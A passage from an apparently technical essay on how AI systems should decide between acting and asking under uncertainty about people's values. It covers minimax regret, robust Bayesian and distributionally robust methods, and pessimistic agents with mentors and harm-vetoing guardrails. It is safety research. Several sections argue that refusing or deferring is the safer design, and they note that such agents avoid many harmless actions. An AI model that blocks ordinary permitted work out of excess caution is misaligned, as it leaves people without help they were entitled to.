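In the act-or-ask example, let the system act with probability x and ask otherwise. Its regret is 1 − x under A, 10x under B and 10,000x under C. The largest of these is as small as possible when A and C tie:

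1 − x = 10,000x, so x = 1/10,001

The regret is then about 0.9999 under A and C, and 0.001 under B. A smaller x would raise the regret under A, and a larger x would raise it under C.

Suppose the prior puts weight c on C and the rest on A. Acting then has a Bayesian regret of 10,000c and asking has 1 − c. The designer will choose the option with the smaller regret, so the prior that maximises the designer's regret makes the two equal, which happens when c = 1/10,001. The designer's regret is again about 0.9999. This least favourable prior puts almost all its weight on A, 1/10,001 on C and nothing on B.

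That weight on C, about ten times the one in the stated prior, is the point at which the designer has no good option. It isn't an estimate of how many people have those values. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar for a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The worst prior made no distinction between the machines, so it gave no information about which was better.

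Randomising lowers the worst-case regret in this example by only about 0.0001, because always asking already has a worst-case regret of 1. If C is true, the randomising system also still acts about once in 10,000 times, causing the full loss of 10,000. Worst-case regret averages this loss over the system's own random choices, so anyone who shares Christiano's concern would probably accept the extra 0.0001 and always ask. Randomising helps more with the quick and careful drafts from the earlier example. A system that writes the quick draft with probability 4/7 has an expected regret of about 1.7 whether the person cares about speed or quality, while one that always writes the quick draft has a worst-case regret of 3.

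The theorem also implies that if the best policy for every prior meets the same averaged bound when that prior is correct, then some single policy meets that bound whatever the truth is. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this argument to show that the minimax regret for n decisions among k actions is at most √(2kn), even when an adversary fixes all the losses in advance. With 100 actions and a million decisions, the bound is about 14,100. Their proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists but does not construct one.

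Thompson sampling with a fixed prior need not be that algorithm. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) warns that a method can do well under every prior by adapting to each one without supplying an algorithm for the worst case. Even the least favourable prior doesn't determine the right policy. In the act-or-ask example, acting and asking tie under that prior, so always acting is an optimal response to it, yet always acting has a worst-case regret of 10,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same point in general, and note that with finitely many policies the minimax solution has to mix several optimal responses.

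They also searched for minimax policies numerically, by alternately adjusting a policy and a prior. On problems with five states, two actions and unknown dynamics, they compared an approximate minimax policy with one policy optimised for a uniform prior and another optimised for the worst prior they found. The minimax policy was the most robust of the three across six priors.

### Helping someone whose preferences change

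*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for repeated assistance games. The model has no prior over preferences. Instead, the preferences for all T rounds can be any sequence fixed before the first round. In each round the person acts first and the assistant responds. As in the original model, only the person sees the preference and both receive the same reward, here between 0 and 1.

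Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward with that of the best fixed joint policy, chosen in hindsight. A joint policy tells the person which action to take for each preference and tells the assistant how to answer each action. With 10 preferences, 5 actions for the person and 10 for the assistant, there are already about a trillion joint policies, so an algorithm can't try them all.

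In their solution, the person runs an algorithm that plans for both sides but seldom changes its plan, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the person might take, and each learner tracks which response has earned the most lately. Regret then grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. If the two have agreed on a code beforehand, the person can announce a new plan through a series of actions, and the assistant can adopt it without trial and error. This reduces the growth in regret to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret would be 1,000 instead of about 32,000.

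These figures measure the shortfall from 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. If the best policy would have earned 900,000, the target is about 569,000. A pair could therefore miss more than a third of the possible reward in every round and still have no regret by this measure.

The target is lower because of computing time. Suppose the person has k actions that serve only as signals. The assistant then has at most k different responses, each of which satisfies only some preferences. Finding the best k responses is the same as choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. A simple method, which always adds the set that covers the most new items, closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap at each step and so reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan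 and colleagues extend this result to learning by showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can have regret that becomes negligible per round against a larger share.

The bound also depends on the sequence of preferences being fixed in advance. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has two signals, and the reward is 1 if the assistant names the right preference. Suppose also that an adversary chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. If the assistant would name two of the preferences correctly more than half the time, it must usually interpret one signal as the first and the other signal as the second. It would then name the third correctly at most half the time, whichever signal the person sends, so the adversary can always choose a preference that the assistant is no more than 50% likely to name. A fixed joint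 policy that ignores the rarest preference would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. The regret over T rounds is therefore at least T/6, or 1/6 per round, however long the two have to learn.

People's preferences respond to what a system has done for them, though they are unlikely to change in the most damaging way possible. The guarantee for fixed sequences doesn't cover such responses. It also requires the person to follow the prescribed algorithm and the assistant to observe the true reward after every round. The second condition is hard to meet when the reward represents someone's values.

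### Limiting the worst cases under every prior

Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) show in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* that a bound that holds for every hypothesis can also limit the bad tail of the regret. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases, such as the worst 5%.

They begin with an existing algorithm that uses no prior. For every model M in a given class, its total regret exceeds a threshold B with probability at most δ. The threshold is the same for every model. Now draw the model from any prior q:

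P(regret > B) = Σ over M of q(M) × P(regret > B given M) ≤ Σ over M of q(M) × δ = δ

The weights add up to 1, so they drop out. Regret over K episodes of H steps can't exceed KH when rewards are between 0 and 1, so the average over the worst fraction β is at most B + KH × δ/β. Setting δ to β/(KH) makes the second term equal to 1, and the bound then holds under every prior.

The constants make this bound useless for small problems. With three states, two actions, ten steps per episode and β = 5%, it exceeds the largest possible regret even after a billion episodes. However, Bongole and colleagues construct a prior under which, for a fixed number of states, no algorithm can improve on the bound's growth rate by more than logarithmic factors.

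Their model assumes the rewards are known and only the effects of the system's actions are uncertain, so the result does not yet cover uncertain values. The averaging step would still apply if someone proved a similar bound for every reward function in a set. The act-or-ask example shows the benefit. Asking has a regret of at most 1 under each hypothesis, so its average regret in the worst 1% of cases is at most 1 under any prior. For acting, the same average is about 20 under the stated prior and about 110 if C has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

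### Someone has to choose the set

Critics object that a bound for "every possible set of values" covers only the hypotheses in a set that someone has drawn up. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows why that set can't include everything. Suppose a policy has d objectives, such as survival after a transplant and fewer deaths on the waiting list, and we know only that two people never prefer a worse result on any objective. Finding the outcome with the highest combined utility can then require an amount of information that grows exponentially with d.

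Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assume that each person gives every objective a fixed weight. Learning the weights took about 40 questions per participant. Predictors based on large language models, which also had the participants' written explanations, were no more accurate. Judged by the participants' combined weights, the current US policy for allocating hearts achieves 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for those weights achieves 95%. Fixed weights worked well here, but they can't represent someone who would reject any gain in survival that pushed waiting-list deaths above a certain limit, so a worst-case bound over fixed weights doesn't cover that person.

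A defender can answer that Bayesian designers also have to choose a set, and then weights within it. If the set might leave out the truth, the designer can make it larger. But enlarging the set can never lower the minimax regret, and a single strange hypothesis can determine the decision.

Suppose a designer adds hypothesis D, under which asking is a catastrophe, perhaps because the person is hiding from someone dangerous and the notification would give them away. Under D, asking has a regret of 10,000 and acting has none. The minimax policy then acts half the time, with an expected regret of 5,000 under both C and D, and the least favourable prior gives the ordinary cases A and B zero probability. If the regret of asking under D were a million, the system would act 99% of the time. A Bayesian who gave D a probability of one in a billion would add at most 0.001 to the average regret of asking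 and would not change policy.

Measuring regret instead of value removes some absurd hypotheses. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that an adversary who wants to minimise value can choose the hypothesis that nothing has value. Every policy has zero regret under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't affect a minimax-regret decision. Asking questions can rule out other absurd hypotheses, although under D the first question would already have done the harm.

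The designer then has to exclude D as too improbable but keep C, which is also improbable. This takes a judgement about probabilities, but a much rougher one than a full prior requires, because the designer only has to decide whether each hypothesis is probable enough to keep. An ambiguity set, which contains priors close to the stated one, makes more use of the designer's probabilities while still guarding against errors in them.

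## The case for protecting against priors close to the stated one

Few designers would call their prior exact or worthless. Someone who gives C a probability of 1 in 100,000 might find 1 in 20,000 just as reasonable, but not 1 in 2. Robust Bayesian analysis reflects this partial trust by considering a set of priors that includes the stated one and others close to it. It judges each decision by its worst average result under any prior in the set.

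Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Its usual decision rule has the name Γ-minimax, where Γ is the set of priors. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give one version for losses and one for regret. The regret version scores a policy π by

max over q in Γ of BR(π, q)

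and picks the policy with the lowest score. If Γ contains only the stated prior, the score is the Bayesian regret. If Γ contains every prior, it is the worst-case regret.

If the real distribution of users' values lies in Γ, the score is also a guaranteed upper limit on the average regret over those users. If Γ contains, for example, just the stated prior and the earlier population in which C is true of one user in 10,000, the system asks.

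### A small chance that the prior is useless

A designer can't list every alternative prior by hand, so Γ needs a rule. One of the oldest rules is contamination, which *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) credits to the statistician Peter Huber. In the notation of Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, adapted slightly, each prior in the set has the form

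q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × h

Here p is the stated prior, h is the contamination, and ε measures how much the designer doubts p. It is as if p were right with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the designer knew nothing.

An average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

BR(π, q) = (1 − ε) × BR(π, p) + ε × BR(π, h)

Only the last term depends on h. If h can be any distribution, this term is largest when h puts all its weight on the hypothesis where π has the most regret. The score is therefore

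(1 − ε) × BR(π) + ε × WR(π)

In the act-or-ask example, acting scores (1 − ε) × 0.5999 + 10,000ε and asking scores (1 − ε) × 0.95 + ε. Acting wins once ε exceeds about 0.000035, or 1 in 28,600.

That judgement is more comfortable than choosing between 1 and 4.5 in 100,000 for C. The designer only has to decide whether the chance that the whole prior is useless exceeds 1 in 28,600, and it would take remarkable confidence to say no. With ε at 1%, the expected loss is about 101 for acting and 0.95 for asking. If the stated prior is right, asking adds 0.35 to the average loss per decision.

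### A cap on the worst case

Someone who dislikes choosing ε can cap the worst-case loss directly. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed considering only policies whose worst-case loss exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount, then taking the one with the lowest average loss under a guessed prior.

Protecting against nearby priors is most useful when there is an option between the extremes. Suppose the system can also back up the person's files before carrying out the plan. That takes a little time but makes the catastrophe under C mostly repairable.

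| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 10,000 |
| Back up, then act | 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 0.79 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

The average alone favours acting and the worst case alone favours asking. With a cap of 20, the system makes the backup.

Contamination gives the same answer for any ε between about 0.00002 and 0.009. Dividing the contamination score by 1 − ε turns it into BR + ε/(1 − ε) × WR, so ε determines the weight on worst-case regret. Capping worst-case regret is equivalent to weighting it this way, and a strict cap corresponds to a large weight. Koenker and Gu (2026) describe this equivalence in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes* for a standard problem, estimating a number θ from one measurement with normally distributed noise of variance 1.

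Reporting the measurement itself has an expected squared error of 1 whatever θ is. If the prior puts half its weight on θ = −2 and half on θ = 2, the ordinary Bayes estimate always lies between those two values. Its squared error is then about 64 if θ is really 10, and grows without limit as θ moves further away. With ε = 0.2, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate has a worst expected squared error of about 1.67. The contaminating distribution behind it puts considerable weight at 0 and a little at points beyond −2 and 2, all values that the stated prior rules out.

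Koenker and Gu quote an older complaint that such estimates are "extremely messy", but they compute the estimates easily with modern optimisation software. Sometimes the Bayes estimate needs no correction. For example, if θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the prior puts half its weight at each end, the Bayes estimate already has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

The Hodges–Lehmann cap has an advantage for anyone concerned about individual users, because it applies even to a single user whose values match C. A Γ-minimax score limits the average over a population whose distribution lies in Γ, and guarantees little for that user. Like any limit on expected regret, though, the cap allows randomising. With no backup available and a cap of 100, the best policy still acts 1% of the time.

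### Regret or loss, before or after the evidence

Minimising average loss and minimising average regret lead to the same policy under one prior, but Lim and Park point out that they can lead to different policies under several, because the best achievable value changes from one prior to the next. The loss version shares a weakness with worst-case value. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that its worst case favours states of distress in which every action performs poorly.

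For example, suppose the designer adds a hypothesis under which the person loses 20,000 if the system acts and 20,001 if it asks, and that losses under the other hypotheses equal the regrets in the original table. With contamination, the new hypothesis is the worst case for both options, so C drops out of the comparison and acting wins at every ε. Under the regret version, the new hypothesis adds a regret of only 0 for acting and 1 for asking, so C still counts.

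Learning causes a subtler problem. A Bayesian with one prior can plan for every possible observation and will still agree with the plan after seeing the data. Lim and Park note that Γ-minimax policies don't generally have this property, and *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) finds that it matters whether the designer applies the worst case before or after the data arrive.

The quick and careful drafts show how this happens. With no outside editor, the quick draft has a regret of 3 if quality matters, and the careful draft has a regret of 4 if speed matters. Suppose the designer puts the probability that quality matters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the system gets a hint that is right 60% of the time. If the system doesn't randomise, its best plan is to follow the hint, which has a worst average regret of 1.48, compared with 2.1 for always writing the quick draft.

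The hint then arrives and points to quality. Updating every prior in the set puts the probability that quality matters between 0.39 and 0.78. The worst average regret is now about 2.33 for the quick draft and 2.43 for the careful one, so the system drops its plan and writes the quick draft. When the system made the plan, it evaluated the whole plan against a single worst-case prior. Now it evaluates each draft against that draft's own worst-case prior, which is the one that started at 0.7 for the quick draft and the one that started at 0.3 for the careful draft.

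A system that reconsiders in this way writes the quick draft after either hint, so its worst average regret is 2.1, and the guarantee of 1.48 no longer applies. The designer can make the system stick to the plan, but then it sometimes takes an action that looks wrong by its current standard. In the extreme case where Γ contains every prior and the observation was possible under every hypothesis, updating each prior leaves the set unchanged, so the system learns nothing.

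Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, avoid part of the difficulty by varying only the part of the prior that data can't revise. If the rest varied too, they argue, the worst case may come from a prior that fits the data very badly. Their approach suits cases like C, where doubts about the prior matter most. If someone's everyday choices about files are equally likely under A and C, no number of those choices will change the odds between the two.

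### Priors within a fixed distance

Operations researchers developed a closely related approach called distributionally robust optimisation. A designer chooses a set of distributions, known as an ambiguity set, and minimises the worst expected loss over it. Some ambiguity sets contain all distributions whose mean and variance are close to given values. Others contain all distributions within some distance of a central one.

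A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q, p) = Σ over θ of q(θ) × ln(q(θ)/p(θ))

which is 0 when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. A KL ball of radius ρ contains every q with KL(q, p) ≤ ρ. It holds infinitely many priors, but finding the worst one takes only a search over a single number.

Write R for the regret of a fixed policy under each hypothesis. For any λ > 0, let t be the stated prior reweighted towards high regret:

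t(θ) = p(θ) × exp(R(θ)/λ) / Z, where Z = E[exp(R/λ)] under p

Putting t into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q, t) = KL(q, p) − (average of R under q)/λ + ln Z

The left side can't be negative. For every q in the ball, therefore,

average of R under q ≤ λρ + λ ln E[exp(R/λ)]

This holds for every λ, so the tightest limit comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. If some λ puts t exactly at distance ρ from p, then t is in the ball and reaches the limit. (If ρ is too large for that, the limit approaches the largest regret as λ shrinks to 0.) So the worst average over the ball is

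inf over λ > 0 of λρ + λ ln E[exp(R/λ)]

The formula requires the average of exp(R/λ) to be finite for some λ, which is always true when regrets are bounded. Economists call its second term the entropic risk. Melo (2026) uses this connection in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* to study people who must spend resources to get information and don't fully trust their priors.

With ρ = 0.001, the best λ for acting is about 2,750, and the worst average is about 4.3 for acting and 0.96 for asking. The worst prior for acting raises the probability of C from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,650 and barely changes the ratio of A's probability to B's. Asking has the lower worst average once ρ exceeds about 0.000033.

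### CVaR as a set of priors

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases, is also a statement about priors. Let α be the fraction of cases left out, so that α = 0.95 means averaging over the worst 5%. CVaR then equals the worst average under any prior that gives each hypothesis at most 1/(1 − α) times its stated weight.

To maximize the average regret, an adversary would give the worst hypothesis as much weight as the limit allows, then do the same for the next worst, and so on until the weights add to 1. The hypotheses that receive weight are the worst 1 − α of the stated prior, in their original proportions, and their average regret is the CVaR.

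There is a one-number formula here too. For any threshold s, the average of R under a prior in the set is at most s plus the average excess of R over s. No prior in the set can make that excess more than 1/(1 − α) times what it is under p. Hence

CVaR = min over s of s + E[max(R − s, 0)]/(1 − α)

with equality when s is the regret that separates the worst 1 − α of cases from the rest.

At α = 0.95, each weight can grow by a factor of 20. For acting, C rises to 0.0002 and B to 0.9998, which leaves nothing for A:

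0.9998 × 10 + 0.0002 × 10,000 ≈ 12

Against asking, the adversary puts all the weight on A, which gives a score of 1. Asking wins by a wide margin, and it wins for any α above about 0.40.

Most of the 12 comes from B, however. Under the worst prior, almost everyone mildly dislikes the plan, while C is still true of only 1 person in 5,000. The warning from contamination comes from moving weight directly to C. A designer who chose CVaR because of rare catastrophes should check which hypotheses account for the result, since a 5% tail consists mainly of mild dislike. Melo notes that CVaR can remove hypotheses from the worst prior entirely, as it removes A here, while a KL ball never does, because the reweighting factor exp(R/λ) is always positive.

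### Sets built from what the system has learned

Once a system has data, an ambiguity set can surround its current beliefs. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) build two such sets in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*. Both contain distributions over outcomes, such as whether a user complains, and the posterior over hypotheses determines the shape of each set.

The posterior predictive is the probability of each outcome, averaged over hypotheses. Their first set is a KL ball around it:

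KL(q, average over θ of P(outcome | θ)) ≤ ε

(ε is now a radius, as in their paper.) The second set measures the divergence from each hypothesis separately and averages afterwards:

average over θ of KL(q, P(outcome | θ)) ≤ ε

The change in order moves the set's centre and can leave the set empty. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, one giving a complaint a probability of 1% and the other 50%. The first set is centred on the posterior predictive, 25.5%. The second is centred on about 9%, because averaging the divergences amounts to averaging the log-odds. The second set is also empty unless ε is at least 0.26, since no single distribution is close to both hypotheses.

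Suppose complaints never happen under the first hypothesis. Any distribution that allows complaints is then infinitely far from that hypothesis, so the second set contains no such distribution, even though the posterior predictive still gives complaints a 25% probability. This is a serious defect for safety, but it can't arise in the models that Dellaporta and colleagues concentrate on, where every hypothesis allows the same outcomes.

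In those models the second set has a practical advantage. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the posterior predictive has tails so heavy that exp(loss/λ) can have an infinite average, in which case the KL formula can't be used. The second set is a KL ball around an ordinary normal distribution, for which the formula works. On a stock portfolio problem, it gave results comparable to those of an earlier Bayesian method in far less computing time.

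### Hypotheses that leave something open

In all these methods, each hypothesis makes exact predictions and only the weights are uncertain. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, puts the uncertainty inside the hypotheses. It uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. A hypothesis can then be that a person will approve of tidying at least 70% of the time, with everything else left open. Such a hypothesis is more likely to be true than one that makes an exact prediction.

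Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let a hypothesis M assign a closed convex set of distributions over observations to each action. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of an action under M is its expected reward if nature picks the worst distribution. The maximin value v(M) is the value of the best action by this standard. Regret over T rounds is

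T × v(M) − expected total reward

for the worst environment that M allows.

This benchmark is modest. Suppose that under M people approve of tidying between 70% and 100% of the time, and of a new folder system between 20% and 100%. Then v(M) is 0.7. If this person in fact approves of tidying 70% of the time and always likes the new folders, a system that only ever tidies has no regret under M, even though it would get 0.3 more approval per round by making new folders. But regret has to be low for every true hypothesis in the class. If the class also contains the hypothesis that people always like new folders, the benchmark rises to 1 and the system has to discover this. Appel and Kosoy chose the benchmark because regret measured against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

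The algorithm predicts what each action will lead to, then chooses among actions by weighing likely regret against what it would learn. The predictions come from a simulated betting market with one bettor per hypothesis. When the market's predictions contradict the true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor tends to win. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can own more than the total, the true hypothesis's bettor can't keep winning forever, so the predictions can't be wrong for long. The bound on their total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 19.

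A market's predictions can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high if the hypothesis doesn't specify exact rewards. If M implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a market that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts M but still overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

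The resulting bound has the form

regret ≤ 2T × D + (limit on total overoptimism) + 2Tδ

where δ is the chance that the predictions fail. D measures how much regret per round could remain under hypotheses that the system's actions do little to expose. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, repeated T times, regret grows as H√(S³AT) up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million repetitions the two growth terms are 1,000 and 10,000, although the new algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

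Applying this to human values requires an observable measure of them, because Appel and Kosoy assume that the system can calculate its reward, between 0 and 1, from what it observes. Someone's approval could serve as that measure, but then the bound would cover approval, which may differ from what the person values.

### How large a set, and what it can reach

All of these methods replace one judgement with another. Giacomini and colleagues admit that the radius of a KL ball has no easily interpretable scale, so they recommend deriving it from a quantity that is easier to interpret. For example, a designer who thinks C might be true of as many as 1 person in 10,000 can calculate and use the radius this requires, which is about 0.00014.

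Data can help when there are many users. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a designer with independent samples can choose limits on the mean and variance so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. Dellaporta and colleagues define sets whose smallest safe radius depends on the true distribution, so in practice they suggest estimating that radius from data. Neither approach is much use for a hypothesis as rare as C, which would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000 users.

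It may be better to report the point at which the decision changes than to choose a radius. In the act-or-ask example, those points are ε = 0.000035, ρ = 0.000033 and α = 0.40. A designer can then see that a tiny doubt about the prior reverses the decision, without settling exactly how much to doubt it.

A larger radius can't fix every prior, though. Suppose the designer had given C no weight and B the full 0.05. Any q that gives C some weight is then infinitely far from p in KL divergence, so no KL ball contains it. CVaR limits C's weight to 20 times its stated weight, which is still zero. The worst average for acting is therefore at most 10 at any radius and any α. If the loss from a delay under A were 12 instead of 1, neither method would ever recommend asking. Giacomini and colleagues show that, in general, the worst prior stays within the support of the stated one even as the radius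 goes to infinity. Contamination can give C weight, and would recommend asking once ε passed about 0.0011.

A set of priors defined by a mean and variance can also include priors that give weight to hypotheses the stated prior gives none. In the office example, a prior split evenly between θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 has the same mean and variance as one with 2% at 0, 2% at 1 and the rest at 0.5.

But a set that covers every hypothesis on the list also covers the absurd ones. Under hypothesis D, for example, asking reveals someone's hiding place and has a regret of 10,000. With D on the list, contamination adds ε × 10,000 to the regret of both acting and asking. These terms cancel, so a system that doesn't randomise acts at every ε, as it would under the stated prior. A KL ball leaves out D if the stated prior gave it no weight, for the same reason it would leave out C.

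Sivaganesan and Berger restrict the contamination to distributions with a single peak. This rules out some strange alternatives when the unknown is a number, such as how much someone prefers paperclips to staples. C and D don't lie on a numerical scale, so the restriction can't separate them.

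## The case for asking a person when a plausible hypothesis warns of harm

Robust Bayesian methods still compare averages, so they can act on C's prediction of harm only if some prior in the set gives C enough weight. Another proposal relies less on the prior, using it with the data only to select which hypotheses are plausible enough to consider. If any of those hypotheses predicts serious harm from an action, the system doesn't take that action on its own, and it asks a person when it has no safe alternative.

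In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) illustrates the idea with a robot facing two doors. Under one theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under another, equally likely theory, it gets cake on the left and nothing on the right. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it has a 25% chance of killing people, while a robot that considers both goes right, because neither theory predicts deaths there.

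Averaging would also send this robot to the right, because the theory that predicts deaths has half the weight. The two approaches differ when only an unlikely hypothesis predicts harm. In the same talk, Bengio suggests refusing any action whose average probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the act-or-ask example, acting has an average probability of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would allow it. A system that used the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis would refuse to act as long as C counted as plausible.

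### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a list of world-models, each of which predicts future observations and rewards, and a posterior over them. At every step, the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps just enough of the top ones for their combined weight to exceed β. It values each policy by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest value.

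A larger β makes the agent more pessimistic. With β = 0.99, an agent with the stated prior over A, B and C would keep A and B and ignore C. It would keep C only if β were at least 0.99999.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to calculate the value of letting the mentor act. It defers if this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the mentor's value is 0.8 and the pessimistic value is 0.3, the agent defers a quarter of the time.

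The agent also defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0. For example, if the top models include the hypothesis that nothing has value, the agent defers to the mentor on every decision until the data rule that hypothesis out.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. The theorem doesn't bound how long any of this takes. It also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so damage already done doesn't count against the agent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for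 Help*, criticise this kind of comparison for that reason.

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before, such as the deletion of an irreplaceable file. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. Imagine an "alarm" model that matches the true world-model until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

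(1 − β) / (prior weight of the alarm model)

Until the event happens, the alarm model and the true model make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights. If the true model keeps a reasonable weight, so does the alarm model, and the agent keeps the alarm model under consideration whenever its weight exceeds 1 − β. While it does, any policy that would cause the event now has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either finds a better policy or defers.

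The theorem assumes that the true world-model is on the list, and the results about matching the mentor also require the real mentor to be among the mentor-models. Real rewards must stay above some positive level. To ensure that the list contains the alarm model, Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a computer could run within certain time and memory limits, and they consider only events that a computer could detect within slightly tighter limits. The calculations are feasible only for very simple lists.

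The theorem does not require the event to be bad, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a first deletion will also avoid many harmless new actions until its mentor has tried them.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

The proof holds only if the true hypothesis keeps its weight even when the data happen to be misleading. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of the argument.

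Let w(θ) be the current posterior weight of each hypothesis, and let θ* be the true one. The system's prediction for the next observation z is the weighted average

M(z) = Σ over θ of w(θ) × P(z | θ)

By Bayes' rule, the new weight of the truth is w(θ*) × P(z | θ*) / M(z). Turning this upside down gives

1 / new w(θ*) = (1 / w(θ*)) × M(z) / P(z | θ*)

The truth generates z, so to find the expected value we multiply by P(z | θ*) and add up over every z that is possible under θ*. The P(z | θ*) terms cancel:

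expected value of 1 / new w(θ*) = (1 / w(θ*)) × Σ over possible z of M(z) ≤ 1 / w(θ*)

The sum can't exceed 1 because M is a probability distribution. If the truth allows every observation that the other hypotheses allow, the sum is exactly 1, and the inverse posterior is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In general, the inverse posterior is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is no higher than its current value.

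For example, suppose C is true and has weight 1/2, with A as its only rival, so C's inverse posterior is 2. The person then makes one of two choices, the first of which has probability 0.12 under C and 0.88 under A. The inverse posterior rises to about 8.3 if the person makes the first choice and falls to about 1.14 if they make the second. Its average under C is still 2.

Ville's inequality states that a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating the inverse posterior as the price of a share that nobody could expect to profit by holding. If the price had more than a 1 in k chance of multiplying by k, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting for that moment to sell.

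The inverse posterior starts at 1/prior(θ*). Setting k = 1/δ, we get that with probability at least 1 − δ,

posterior(θ*) ≥ δ × prior(θ*) at all times

This limit holds however the system chooses its actions, and it is close to the best possible. Suppose a particular first observation is certain under A and has probability δ under C, and the two hypotheses agree about everything afterwards. If C is true and its prior weight is small, then with probability δ its weight drops to about δ times the prior and stays there.

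### From a list of hypotheses to a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues use this to build a guardrail, a check that can veto an agent's actions. They keep a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all the more probable ones. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so the list includes every hypothesis with a posterior of α or more. It follows that if

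α < δ × prior(θ*)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is always on the list, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis on the list

The guardrail rejects any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a chosen threshold.

With a prior of 0.00001 for hypothesis C and δ = 0.01, the cut-off α must be below one in ten million. Under Cohen and Hutter's theorem, if the alarm model has a prior weight of 0.00001, keeping the chance of an unprecedented event to 1% likewise requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million.

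Bengio and colleagues don't need the cut-off when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They take the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. After enough observations, the probability of harm under that hypothesis is never below the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. An agent that learns as it acts changes the data it sees, so the version with the cut-off applies here.

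### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. The prior gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the run ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Otherwise a run lasts 25 pulls or until the guardrail rejects every arm.

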